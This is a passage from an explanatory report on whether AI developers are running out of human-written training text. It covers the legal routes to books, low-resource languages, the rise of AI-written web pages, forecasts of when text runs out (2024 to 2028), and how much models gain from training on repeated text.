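Other cases could still change how much text AI companies can legally use. The same month, the publishers Hachette, Cengage and Elsevier and the novelist Scott Turow sued Google in New York. They claim that Google trained its Gemini models on books that publishers had supplied only for limited purposes such as Google Books. Publishers also accuse Meta of taking more than 267 terabytes from pirate libraries. The Anthropic ruling is one trial judge's decision, so it doesn't bind the courts that will hear these claims.

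The ruling made buying printed books attractive. Anthropic had already spent tens of millions of dollars in a year on millions of them, in a secret programme called Project Panama. Workers cut off the spines, fed the pages through fast scanners and sent the remains for recycling. According to TMTPost, drawing on reporting by 404 Media, several AI companies were buying books through a data broker called ISBNdb by July 2026, in orders of 1,000 to 1 million. The companies had no preference for any subject or author and hardly seemed to care about the price.

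These book purchases add little text. Villalobos and colleagues examined a sample of books that averaged about 590,000 characters, or roughly 140,000 tokens. At that length, a million books contain 0.14 trillion tokens, and even the 111 million titles in ISBNdb's catalogue would contain only about 16 trillion. Developers presumably buy books for the quality of the writing. Age matters too, because a book printed before 2022 almost certainly contains no chatbot-written text, as ISBNdb advertises.

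The other lawful way to get text is to license it. Oli Huggins of Packt Publishing told reporters that AI companies were offering about $10 per book for the right to train on it permanently, which he considered far too little. At that price, a trillion tokens of books would cost about $70 million. Companies that plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres could afford many times more, so price is unlikely to limit them. Some owners won't sell, though, and nobody could find the owners of much of the web.

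### Languages with little text

Estimates of the total amount of text reveal little about any particular language. English dominates the web, but researchers disagree about its share. Villalobos and colleagues cite figures of 20%, 45% and 59% from three sources. If Common Crawl contains too much English because its crawlers miss pages in other languages, the indexed web could be up to 2.25 times larger than Villalobos and colleagues estimated.

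The supply of text varies widely between languages. Chinese accounts for only 1.3% of web content, according to figures from the tracking company W3Techs that Stan (2026) cites in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, compared with nearly half for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese. If pages in every language had the same amount of text, 1.3% of the indexed web would be less than 7 trillion tokens, of which perhaps a fifth would be usable. The true figure could easily be several times higher, given how much the estimates for English differ. Even so, the public Chinese web seems unlikely to have supplied most of the roughly 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used for its Qwen3 models.

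Chinese people write as much as anyone, but much of it is inside apps. Stan reports that WeChat and Douyin do not share their data with outside developers, and that Chinese publishers have begun to ban AI training in their terms. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build checked training datasets by 2028 in fields such as manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance and self-driving cars. These may well produce good specialist systems, but factory records are a poor replacement for the everyday prose that gave language models their breadth. Chinese developers can get that breadth more easily by also training on English, since much of what a model learns about chemistry or contract law doesn't depend on the language.

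The shortage is much worse for smaller languages. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a Romanian collection of 92 billion words from nine sources, most of it from the web. That is 131 billion tokens, enough for a model of about 6.5 billion parameters under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The project reports the size in words because a program designed to split English into tokens can give a very different count for the same Romanian page. Any estimate of the world's text in tokens also depends on the program used to split it.

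Developers of Tamil models have had to use a lot of machine-made text. Many Tamil speakers type their language in Roman letters, but few have published much that way. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a model trained on about 1.35 billion tokens of romanised Tamil, of which people had written only about 20 million. The rest came from machine translation and conversations generated by other models. The developers had much more translated text but limited its use because an earlier model had become worse after training on translated instructions.

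### How much of the web do people still write?

The web also contains more and more AI-written text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl scans between 2019 and August 2026. They used AI-writing detectors and corrected for their errors using texts of known origin and pages from before 2022, when almost every detection must have been false. They estimate that by August 2026, about 24% of pages with a reasonable amount of text contained writing that AI had produced or edited. This share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since.

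A Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), found significant signs of AI writing on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues' estimate for pages entirely in English is much higher, at 33%. Both teams sampled Common Crawl and used the same main detector. Pew reported the detector's results without correcting them, and the two teams may have included different kinds of pages, but it isn't clear that these differences explain a threefold gap. The upward trend is therefore much more certain than the current share of AI writing.

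The share of AI text is higher among new pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI had written or helped to write about 35% of English websites newly published by mid-2025. Bestvater and colleagues found AI text on more than a third of pages dated after the release of ChatGPT, though Pew Research Center notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and that these aren't a random selection. The marketing firm Graphite looked only at news articles, blog posts and lists. It found that about half were written mainly by AI, and that this share had been steady for more than a year, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Even if the share among new articles is steady, the share of the whole web can keep rising, because new pages gradually replace old ones.

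AI writing is spread unevenly across the web. Visokay and colleagues found it on almost 30% of .com pages but only about 6% of American university and government pages. It was also less common on sites that many other important sites link to (12%) than on the least connected ones (28%), which include small businesses, local clubs and personal pages. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites earlier estimates of about 40% for articles on Medium and Quora, but only 2.5% for Reddit posts up to July 2024. A developer can therefore avoid much of the AI-written text by choosing its sources, but doing so excludes most of the web's pages.

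These percentages don't show whether people are writing less. Suppose people used to publish 100 pages a month and AI now adds another 50. A third of new pages are then AI-written, but the supply of human text is the same as before. If the 50 AI pages had instead replaced human ones, half of new pages would be AI-written and the supply of human text would have halved. None of these studies measured whether AI pages are adding to human ones or replacing them. Developers with archives from before late 2022 still have text that is almost free of AI writing.

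The clearest effect of AI-written text is to reduce the growth in usable human text. Even if the indexed web grew by 10% a year, the top of the range that Villalobos and colleagues consider plausible, it would gain only about 50 trillion tokens annually, of which 10 trillion would be usable if the usable share were 20%. If AI wrote a third of that, only about 7 trillion tokens of good new human text would be left each year. Developers would have to find them with detectors that discard some human pages when strict and let some AI pages through when lenient. Text that a person wrote and AI then polished is hard to classify as either.

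The AI pages add some text, but they may contain less that is new. Dolezal and colleagues found that the average similarity in meaning between AI pages was 33% higher than between human ones. They found no significant evidence that the web had become less accurate as AI text spread.

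## When would the supply of text run out?

In the forecasts, text "runs out" in the year when a single training run would use all the good public text, repeated as many times as is useful. After that, developers could still train new models, because they can reuse the same text, but they couldn't keep giving each model more human text than the last. The date depends on how fast the largest training sets grow and how much text exists.

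### The warnings of 2022

The worry about running out of text started with Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that models needed much more text for their size. A few months later, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in a post called *chinchilla's wild implications* that data, not size, was what limited language models at the time. The post argued that more text would bring immense returns and bigger models almost none, so most of the recent landmark models were "wastefully big".

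The post used constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues, which Epoch AI later found to be poorly fitted. With the refitted constants, the argument still holds but is weaker. For DeepMind's Gopher, the loss from too little text falls from 0.22 to 0.13, while the loss from too small a model stays at 0.05.

Early guesses at the supply were very low. Villalobos and colleagues cite one calculation that there was only enough good text to train a model 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. Such a model would need about 2.2 trillion tokens by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Within two years, Meta trained Llama 3 on almost seven times as many.

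In *Will we run out of ML data?*, published in late 2022, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues estimated when the supply of text would run out. They projected demand in two ways, by extending the past growth of training sets and by calculating how much data future compute budgets would require.

| Stock | Median year of exhaustion from past growth (90% range) | Median year from compute (90% range) |
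|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024 (2023–2025) | 2024 (2023–2025) |
| Low-quality text | 2032 (2028–2039) | 2040 (2034–2048) |
| Images | 2046 (2037–2062) | 2038 (2032–2049) |

They put the stock of high-quality text at between 4.6 trillion and 17 trillion words, with a central estimate of 9 trillion. The largest training sets had about 2 trillion words and were doubling every 15.8 months. At that rate they would have reached 9 trillion in August 2025, so the published medians seem about a year too early even with these inputs. The full paper more cautiously predicted that high-quality text would probably run out before 2026 and almost surely before 2027.

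The same researchers saw only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040, based on a poll of some of Epoch AI's staff. So even in 2022, they expected developers to find a way to cope with running out of high-quality text.

The forecast spread widely. Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, repeated it. In *Are We Running Out of Training Data?*, a column for The Information, Palazzolo called the timeline worrying because high-quality text was due to run out that same year.

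In one sense, the supply has already run out. The 2022 estimate of the stock of high-quality text was roughly 10 trillion tokens, and in April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, which it had trained on 15 trillion. Demand had grown faster than Villalobos and colleagues projected, and developers could exceed the estimated supply because that estimate was also much too low.

### What moved the date to 2028

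In their 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues gave a median date of 2028 and an 80% chance that the stock would be fully used between 2026 and 2032. They attribute most of the change to two findings. The RefinedWeb project's success with filtered web pages raised their estimate of good text fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues also found in 2023 that models can train on the same text several times without getting much worse, and accounting for this repetition increased the effective stock by another factor of two to five.

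Together, these findings multiply the estimated stock by 10 to 25. If training sets grow 2.4 times a year, as the revised forecast assumes, they would take 2.6 to 3.7 years to grow that much. This moves the date when text runs out from mid-2024 to between early 2027 and early 2028.

The revised projection assumes that demand grows 2.4 times a year, up from about 1.7 times (a doubling every 15.8 months). This change alone would bring exhaustion closer, but the projected date moved later because a higher estimate of supply more than offset it.

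The later date also falls between the 2022 forecast's dates for running out of high-quality and low-quality text. That makes sense, because much of the text the researchers counted as low-quality in 2022 turned out to be usable after filtering.

### The 2024 forecast, step by step

The simplest projection starts with training sets of about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and multiplies their size by 2.4 each year. The last column below gives the compute needed to train a model on that much text at 20 tokens per parameter.

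| Start of year | Largest training set (trillion tokens) | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2025 | 24 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 58 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 2027 | 138 | 5.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | 332 | 3.3 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029 | 796 | 1.9 × 10²⁹ |

An effective stock of 400 trillion tokens would last until about March 2028, when a compute-optimal training run would take roughly 5 × 10²⁸ operations. Villalobos and colleagues give 400 trillion as the effective stock at the point where the two curves cross, though they usually estimate it at 300 trillion. Growth of 7.5% a year would raise the stock from 300 trillion to 400 trillion in four years, and they considered anything up to 10% plausible.

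Nobody can keep multiplying training sets by 2.4 forever, because training on more text takes more chips and electricity. The researchers therefore made a second projection based on compute. They took an existing forecast of the compute used in the largest training runs, based on growth between 2010 and 2022, and converted each year's figure into tokens with the 20-to-1 rule. The compute forecast is very uncertain, and in some of its scenarios developers spend up to 1% of the world's economic output on compute. The two projections agree closely until about 2030, then the compute-based one slows down.

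The final forecast gives equal weight to two projections, one based on the past trend and the other on the compute forecast. For each year, it averages their probabilities for each possible training set size. Villalobos and colleagues concede that the past trend seems to contradict reasonable assumptions about compute, but they think the mixture represents their uncertainty well.

The mixture helps to explain why the range of dates is lopsided. If demand grew exactly 2.4-fold each year, a stock of 100 trillion tokens would last until August 2026 and a stock of 1,000 trillion until April 2029. Even a stock at the top of the estimated range would run out well before 2032. The later dates come mainly from scenarios where training sets grow more slowly.

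### What could change the date

Because demand for text grows exponentially, at 2.4 times a year, doubling the stock delays exhaustion by only nine and a half months.

This is why the growth of the web hardly matters. A stock of 300 trillion tokens would last until late 2027 if it never grew, and less than six months longer if it grew by 10% a year. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that also using social media posts and private messages, if developers could get them, would add about a year and a half. That calculation doesn't adjust for the quality of the posts and messages.

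Changing the growth rate has a much larger effect. If training sets grew by a factor of 1.7 a year, as in the 2022 forecast, 400 trillion tokens would last until the end of 2030. At a factor of 3.7 a year, Epoch AI's more recent figure for language models, the same supply would last only until late 2026.

The higher rate is hard to reconcile with what developers have disclosed. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in May 2020, on about 300 billion tokens, and Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in April 2025, on 36 trillion. That is growth of about 2.6 times a year. Epoch AI's figure may be higher because its records go back to 2010 and include some tiny early training sets.

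Overtraining also brings the date forward, because it takes more text for the same compute. To judge how far developers would go, Villalobos and colleagues built a simple model of their profits. A developer splits a fixed compute budget, C₀, between training the model and running it for customers:

6 × N × D + 2 × N × I = C₀

The variable I is the number of tokens customers buy. They buy more when the model is better and less when the price is higher, and an exponent sets how strongly they react to each. If a 1% rise in price reduces sales by about 1.1%, the most profitable choice is close to the ordinary 20 training tokens per parameter. If it reduces sales by 2%, a cheaper model is more profitable, with about five times as many tokens per parameter. If customers care even more about both price and quality, the best choice reaches about 100 times the ordinary ratio for a training run of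 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

The researchers chose these exponents by argument rather than measuring them, so the results show what could be profitable more than what developers will do. Fivefold overtraining, which they considered reasonable, would exhaust the text about a year earlier, in 2027, in a training run of only about 6 × 10²⁷ operations. Hundredfold overtraining would have exhausted it in 2025. Meta had overtrained its smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters, almost that much, but the 70-billion-parameter version only about a tenth as much. Developers tend to overtrain their largest models less because it takes so much compute, and the largest models determine how much text developers need.

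The 2028 date also refers to the *effective* stock, which is adjusted upward because models can train on the same text more than once. If only about 100 trillion tokens of distinct web text are usable, as seems likely, a developer on the projected path would have used them all by August 2026 and begun to repeat them. The forecast therefore includes about a year and a half in which developers rely on repeated text.

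### Comparing the forecast with disclosed training sets

Some developers publish the size of their training sets. The last column of the table below gives the simple projection for the release date, assuming steady growth within each year. The last disclosed size comes from MiniMax's 2026 technical report, and the rest come from Epoch AI's records, which run to August 2025.

| Model | Developer | Date | Training set (trillion tokens) | Projected (trillion tokens) |
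|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | April 2024 | 15 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 16 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 15 | 24 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 | 32 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 16 | 38 |
| GLM 4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 23 | 40 |
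| MiniMax-M2 | MiniMax | 2026 (report) | 29 | 58 or more |

The forecast did very well until April 2025. The largest disclosed training set grew by a factor of 2.4 in a year, from 15 trillion to 36 trillion tokens. The later models in the table were trained on far fewer tokens than projected, and none used more than Qwen3.

The later models in the table are weak evidence that the growth has stopped, because none of them came from the world's largest training runs, which are what the forecast covers. Moonshot used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2, less than a hundredth of the compute used in the largest known run. A developer with that budget has little reason to look for 60 trillion tokens.

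Leading closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Google don't usually publish the size of their training sets, and outside estimates vary a lot. Epoch AI's records list 4.9 trillion for GPT-4, while Villalobos and colleagues suggest about 13 trillion tokens for models of its class, assuming their developers followed the 20-to-1 rule. Part of the gap may arise because Epoch's records mix words and tokens. For example, they list 9 trillion for Databricks' DBRX, the equivalent in words of its reported 12 trillion tokens.

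The same records list 150 trillion for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. That would be nearly four times the projection, and more than all the usable text on the web, counted once. But the figure looks like an estimate, and Epoch AI's records do not mark which figures are. If it is right, at least one developer's training data grew much faster than forecast.

Disclosed totals can also overstate how much human writing developers have used, because they may include repeated passages, images converted into tokens, and text generated by other models. As developers use more of that material, training sets can keep growing at the projected rate without using up the human text by the projected date.

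### How far away is 5 × 10²⁸?

Compute is another check, because outsiders can estimate it from what they know about a developer's chips. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. By the 20-to-1 rule, that is enough to train a model on about 41 trillion tokens, close to the 38 trillion projected for that month.

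By September 2026, however, the simple projection had risen to about 106 trillion tokens. Training a compute-optimal model on that many tokens would take 3.4 × 10²⁷ operations, nearly seven times the compute of Grok 4. Either no developer has kept up with the projection, or one has but too little information is public for an estimate.

Training a model on the whole effective stock of text would take 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times as much compute as Grok 4 used. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, developers would reach this scale about 2.9 years after Grok 4's release, in the middle of 2028, which is in line with the original forecast. If the largest run was still no bigger than Grok 4's in September 2026, the same growth from then on would get them there in the middle of 2029.

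Training compute could easily grow more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Developers can increase their largest training runs faster than that only for a while, by using a bigger share of their chips or training for longer. If training compute grew at the same rate as chip sales from Grok 4 onwards, it would take five years to grow a hundredfold, and the text would last until 2030.

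These compute figures also cover all training, including reinforcement learning, which needs much less human text than pretraining. The best amount of text for pretraining grows with the square root of compute, so a developer that spent half its training compute on reinforcement learning would need only about 70% as much text. That would delay exhaustion by almost five months at the usual growth rate.

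Fivefold overtraining is the most likely cause of an earlier shortage. Text would then run out at only 6 × 10²⁷ operations, or 12 times Grok 4's compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, training runs would reach that level about a year and a half after Grok 4, in early 2027, or in spring 2028 if the growth is counted from September 2026.

Epoch AI has updated several of the inputs to its forecast since 2024, but none of the ten analyses in *Data Insights* from mid-September to mid-November 2026 revises the date. Data Stewards, a website about data policy, reports that the AI Index for 2026 still gives the old range of 2026 to 2032. That range is still reasonable, but its early end looks less likely now than it did in 2024. A median date of 2028 or 2029 fits the public evidence on compute somewhat better than 2027 does, unless the leading laboratories are heavily overtraining their largest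 models.

### Has the text already run out?

Two well-known people in AI have been widely quoted as saying that the supply has run out. One is Ilya Sutskever, who told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that pretraining "will unquestionably end" because compute keeps growing while the data does not. CEOInterviews' transcript, *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, has him adding that "we've hit peak data and there'll be no more", while Computing's report, *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, quotes him at the same point as saying "now we've run out".

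The difference in wording matters because peak oil is the moment when production is highest, while a lot of oil is still in the ground. According to a news report of the talk reposted on a blog (Low, 2024), Sutskever thought existing data could still take AI further. He seems to have meant that the supply had stopped growing and developers would have to manage with what there was. If so, he was roughly right, since the indexed web has stayed about the same size for a decade.

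His comparison with fossil fuel is less apt, because training on a book doesn't use it up the way burning uses up oil. The Decoder suggests that he was probably concerned about the knowledge AI systems can extract from data, which copying files doesn't increase.

Elon Musk, who owns xAI, went much further in a livestream a month later. Nairametrics (2025) quotes him as saying that developers had "literally run out of the entire internet", along with every book ever written and all interesting videos. He said this had happened in 2024. Rogelberg (2025), in Fortune, also reports his claim that models had already exhausted human-made data. TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'* includes the same remarks alongside a milder summary, that little real-world data was left and that peak data would come soon.

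Musk's claim is false if it refers to all text. The largest training set disclosed in 2024, Qwen2.5's 18 trillion tokens, is less than 4% of the estimated text on the indexed web. AI companies had not used up the supply of books either, since they were still buying them in bulk in the summer of 2026.

Musk's claim is also very unlikely to be true if he meant all *good* text. Training a compute-optimal model on 100 trillion tokens of usable web text would take about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Fivefold overtraining would reduce this to 6 × 10²⁶, still more than xAI used for Grok 4 the following year. A developer could have trained a small model on that much text with far less compute, but not a frontier model.

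The claim is more plausible for high-quality text that is easy to get. By 2024, developers were training on more text than the 2022 forecast's estimate of the entire high-quality stock, roughly half of which was web text and half curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Much of what remains is harder to collect because someone has to filter it out of messy web pages, scan it from paper or negotiate a licence.

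OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* argues that AI models now draw on data in more dynamic, contextual and private ways. This is a fair reply to Musk, who claimed that developers had used up human data of every kind, but a weaker reply to Sutskever's point. A hospital's records may be very useful to a model that answers questions about its patients, but they do not give developers another internet's worth of training data.

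## Can models learn more from the same text?

The projected date of 2028 assumes that developers will train on the same text several times, so it depends on how much a model gains from repeated text. Better training methods could also get more out of a fixed amount of text. Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words used to train a language model, which suggests that there is a lot of room for improvement.

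### How much is a repeated token worth?

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, some of them for as many as 1,500 epochs, or passes over the training set. They found a formula that converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

D′ = U × (1 + K × (1 − e^(−R/K)))

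U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and K is a constant that they estimated at about 15. The result, D′, takes the place of D in the ordinary scaling law. When R is small, D′ is close to U × (1 + R), which means that repeated tokens count for almost as much as fresh ones. As R grows, D′ approaches a ceiling of U × (1 + K), or 16 times the unique text. For the web's roughly 100 trillion usable tokens, the formula gives:

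| Passes | Tokens processed (trillion) | Equivalent fresh tokens (trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 197 |
| 4 | 400 | 372 |
| 5 | 500 | 451 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 1,048 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 1,489 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1,600 |

The best-known result is that training on the same text four times works nearly as well as training once on four times as much text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens, ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens.

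The constant varies between experiments. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, fitted a version of the formula to their own models and got a K of 4.4 for ordinary networks. With that value, five passes over 100 trillion tokens are worth 363 trillion fresh tokens instead of 451 trillion, and the ceiling is 540 trillion.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters on web text, making 1 to 16 passes over it. The total number of training tokens, counting repeats, ranged from 5 to 300 per parameter. For comparison, they also trained models of each size with a single pass over various amounts of fresh text. If four passes over 1 billion tokens gave the same loss as one pass over 3.4 billion fresh tokens, the 3 billion repeated tokens would have reduced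 the loss as much as 2.4 billion more fresh ones, so each would be worth 0.8 of a fresh token.

By this measure, a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. Further passes were worth less, especially when the model had little text for its size. With 5 training tokens per parameter, the average value of all the repeats had fallen to zero or below by eight epochs. With 300, it was still about 0.65. Chai and Xiong summarise the point at which repeats are worth half as much as fresh tokens with another formula:

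half-value point ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs

At 20 tokens per parameter, 20^0.24 is about 2.05, so the half-value point is 5.5 epochs. At 300 tokens per parameter, it is 10.6. The measured values were slightly lower, at four to five epochs and about ten. At the half-value point, repeated tokens are worth half on average, so the last pass is worth less than half. When Chai and Xiong used their results to predict the best way to train on a fixed amount of text, loss stopped improving at about the same number of epochs.

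If the world's stock of text is 100 trillion unique tokens, a developer who uses it five times processes 400 trillion repeated tokens. At half the value of new tokens, these are worth 200 trillion, for a total of 300 trillion. This matches the effective stock that Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024.

The developer still has to pay to process all 500 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have 25 trillion parameters and take 7.5 × 10²⁸ operations to train, about 150 times as many as Grok 4. The model would be almost 70,000 times the size of the largest in Chai and Xiong's grid, so the figure of 300 trillion is extrapolated far beyond the sizes they tested.

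There is a specific reason for caution. Chai and Xiong also measured the cost of repetition, meaning the extra loss compared with training on the same number of fresh tokens. This cost depended almost entirely on one quantity:

z = (extra epochs) × N/U

For four epochs at 20 training tokens per parameter, there are 5 unique tokens per parameter, so z is 3/5, or 0.6. The formula then gives a penalty of about 0.012 bits per byte, a measure of loss that doesn't depend on how text is split into tokens. This penalty is the same for models of any size, but the benefit of more fresh text shrinks as training sets grow. If both patterns continued, repeating text even for a few epochs would eventually do more harm than good.

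Results from the 8.7-billion-parameter model suggest that repeating text does less harm in larger models. Its loss rose by 0.5%, or only about 0.004 bits per byte, using the refitted scaling law and 4 bytes per token. That is a third of the increase that the formula for repeated text predicts. Four passes therefore look fairly safe for models of that size, but nobody has published a comparable test on a model with trillions of parameters.

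### Why too much repetition does harm

A network might train on a web page that ends "For a plumber in Leeds, call Dave on", followed by a phone number. The first time, it can improve its prediction by learning that digits usually come next. By the thirtieth time, the easiest improvement left is to memorise Dave's number. Memorising it can make the network worse at predicting other plumbers' pages. Loss on the training text keeps falling while loss on new text starts to rise, which statisticians call overfitting.

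In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters on only 75 million tokens, a fortieth of what the 20-to-1 rule recommends. Its loss on new text fell to 4.015 after 16 epochs, then rose for the rest of the 100-epoch run.

The formula for D′ can't describe this, because it lets the value of another pass fall to zero but never below. Lovelace and colleagues therefore count repeated tokens at full value and add a separate penalty for overfitting:

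L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + P × R × N/U

The first three terms are the ordinary scaling law, with repeats included in D. The last is the penalty, which grows with the number of extra passes, R, and with the number of parameters per unique token, N/U, because a large network has more capacity to memorise a small collection. P is a constant that depends on how the developer trains the model. Lovelace and colleagues fitted this formula to hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters. A more flexible version, in which each extra pass does more harm than the one before, fitted even better.

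They then tested whether the new law leads to a better choice of model size and number of epochs, given 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The ordinary scaling law gives 700 million parameters and ten epochs, which resulted in a loss of 3.02. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues gives 950 million parameters and seven epochs, which resulted in a loss of 2.96. The new law gives 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, which resulted in a loss of 2.88.

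A model doesn't always become less useful when its loss on new text rises. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that models could keep their scores on practical tests while this loss went up. One reason is that a wrong answer adds much more to the loss when the model is very confident in it. A model's loss can therefore rise because it has become far too sure of its wrong answers, even if it gives no more of them than before.

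Developers should also spread the repeats out. When Chai and Xiong trained on each portion of text several times in a row, loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when they spread the repeats over separate passes. Changing the order of the portions within each pass made almost no difference. How often text can usefully be repeated also depends on its type. After 16 epochs, a small model trained on computer code had a loss 0.16 above its minimum, while the loss of one trained on books hadn't risen. Code is already more repetitive than prose, so developers should probably repeat it less often.

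Repeating a small part of the training set can waste a surprising amount of compute. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026), 10% of the training tokens came from a repeated pool of documents. The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. For a model with 344 million parameters, this was between 100 and 200, and the model did no better than it could have on fresh text with two-thirds of the compute. Fewer repeats of a larger pool did less harm, and so did thousands of repeats of a tiny one, perhaps because a model can memorise a few pages without using much of its capacity. Web crawls contain many duplicates that filters miss, so some developers may be wasting compute this way unintentionally.

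### Do larger models tolerate less repetition?

Some studies have found that repeating training text harms larger models more, and others have found that model size hardly matters. Chai and Xiong show that both findings can be right, because researchers hold different things constant when they enlarge the model.

| Held constant | Range of model sizes | Result as models grow |
|---|---|---|
| Unique text, at 1 billion tokens | 127 million to 2 billion | The best number of epochs falls from about 15 to 4 |
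| Unique text per parameter, at 2.5 tokens | 23 million to 1.2 billion | The best number stays at about 4 |
| Training tokens per parameter, at 20, half of them from text repeated eight times | 45 million to 1.2 billion | The extra loss falls by a third, from 0.032 to 0.022 bits per byte |

The pattern is explained by z. If the amount of text is fixed, doubling the parameters doubles z, so each extra pass carries a larger penalty. If the text grows along with the model, z stays about the same. The small improvement in the last row occurs because the parameters that store the vocabulary make up a smaller share of a larger network. The results in the table come from web text, but on computer code the best number of epochs fell slightly even when the text grew with the model.

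The first row would apply to developers who have used up the web. They could keep building larger models, but with the same amount of text, each new model would tolerate less repetition than the last.

Researchers have also disagreed about how to use extra compute when the amount of text is fixed. Muennighoff and colleagues advised developers to increase the number of epochs slightly faster than model size, while Lovelace and colleagues recommended larger models and fewer epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants that Muennighoff and colleagues had borrowed from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in loss among the study's single-epoch runs. New constants fitted to those runs explained 99%, and with them the two analyses agreed. Chai and Xiong found that model size and epochs should grow together at first,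 up to about the half-value point. This is compatible with Lovelace and colleagues' advice, which is mainly for developers past that point.

### Stronger regularisation and ensembles

Most of these experiments used training settings that developers chose for plentiful text. One such setting is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter can then stay large only if training on the text keeps enlarging it. Patterns that appear on many pages survive better than a detail that appears once, such as a plumber's phone number, so weight decay discourages memorisation. It is the most common form of regularisation, the general name for methods that reduce overfitting.

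Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens if compute were unlimited. With ordinary settings, larger models and more epochs eventually made the loss worse, and the best loss was 3.75. When the researchers tuned the weight decay for each model, loss fell steadily as models grew. They found that the best value for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. They estimated that an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43. Matching that with ordinary settings would take 2.29 times as much text.

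Ensembles did even better. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained models. These models differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training text, but each seems to have learned somewhat different patterns. Kim and colleagues estimated that an infinite ensemble of infinitely large models would reach a loss of 3.17, equivalent to having 5.17 times as much text. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much.

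Running five models for every user would be expensive, but the developer can instead train one small model on a mix of the original text and text that the ensemble generates. A single model with 300 million parameters trained this way kept 83% of the benefit of an ensemble of eight models of the same size.

These gains are in addition to those from repetition, because Kim and colleagues had already chosen the best number of epochs for the ordinary settings. They also require much more compute. Under the 20-to-1 rule, a model trained on 200 million tokens should have 10 million parameters. The five-model ensemble had 7 billion parameters in total, and its members made about 16 passes over the text, so training it took roughly 10,000 times as much compute as training the 10-million-parameter model. Even the best single model, whose gain was equivalent to having 2.09 times as much text, took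 about 1,000 times as much.

A compute-optimal pass over 100 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. 1,000 times that is 6,000 times the compute used for Grok 4, so developers won't be able to apply the full recipe to the whole web for many years, if ever. They could use a version that needs less compute, or apply the recipe to a small collection of especially good text.

Kim and colleagues tried something like the second option by giving an existing model further training on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models, each trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on 73 billion tokens. They describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but the single model used settings from an earlier study. With those settings, a single model trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 30.6%, and adjusting the amount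 of text processed in each step raised this to 34.5%. Better settings might have improved the 73-billion-token model too, so the gain from ensembling alone is probably smaller.

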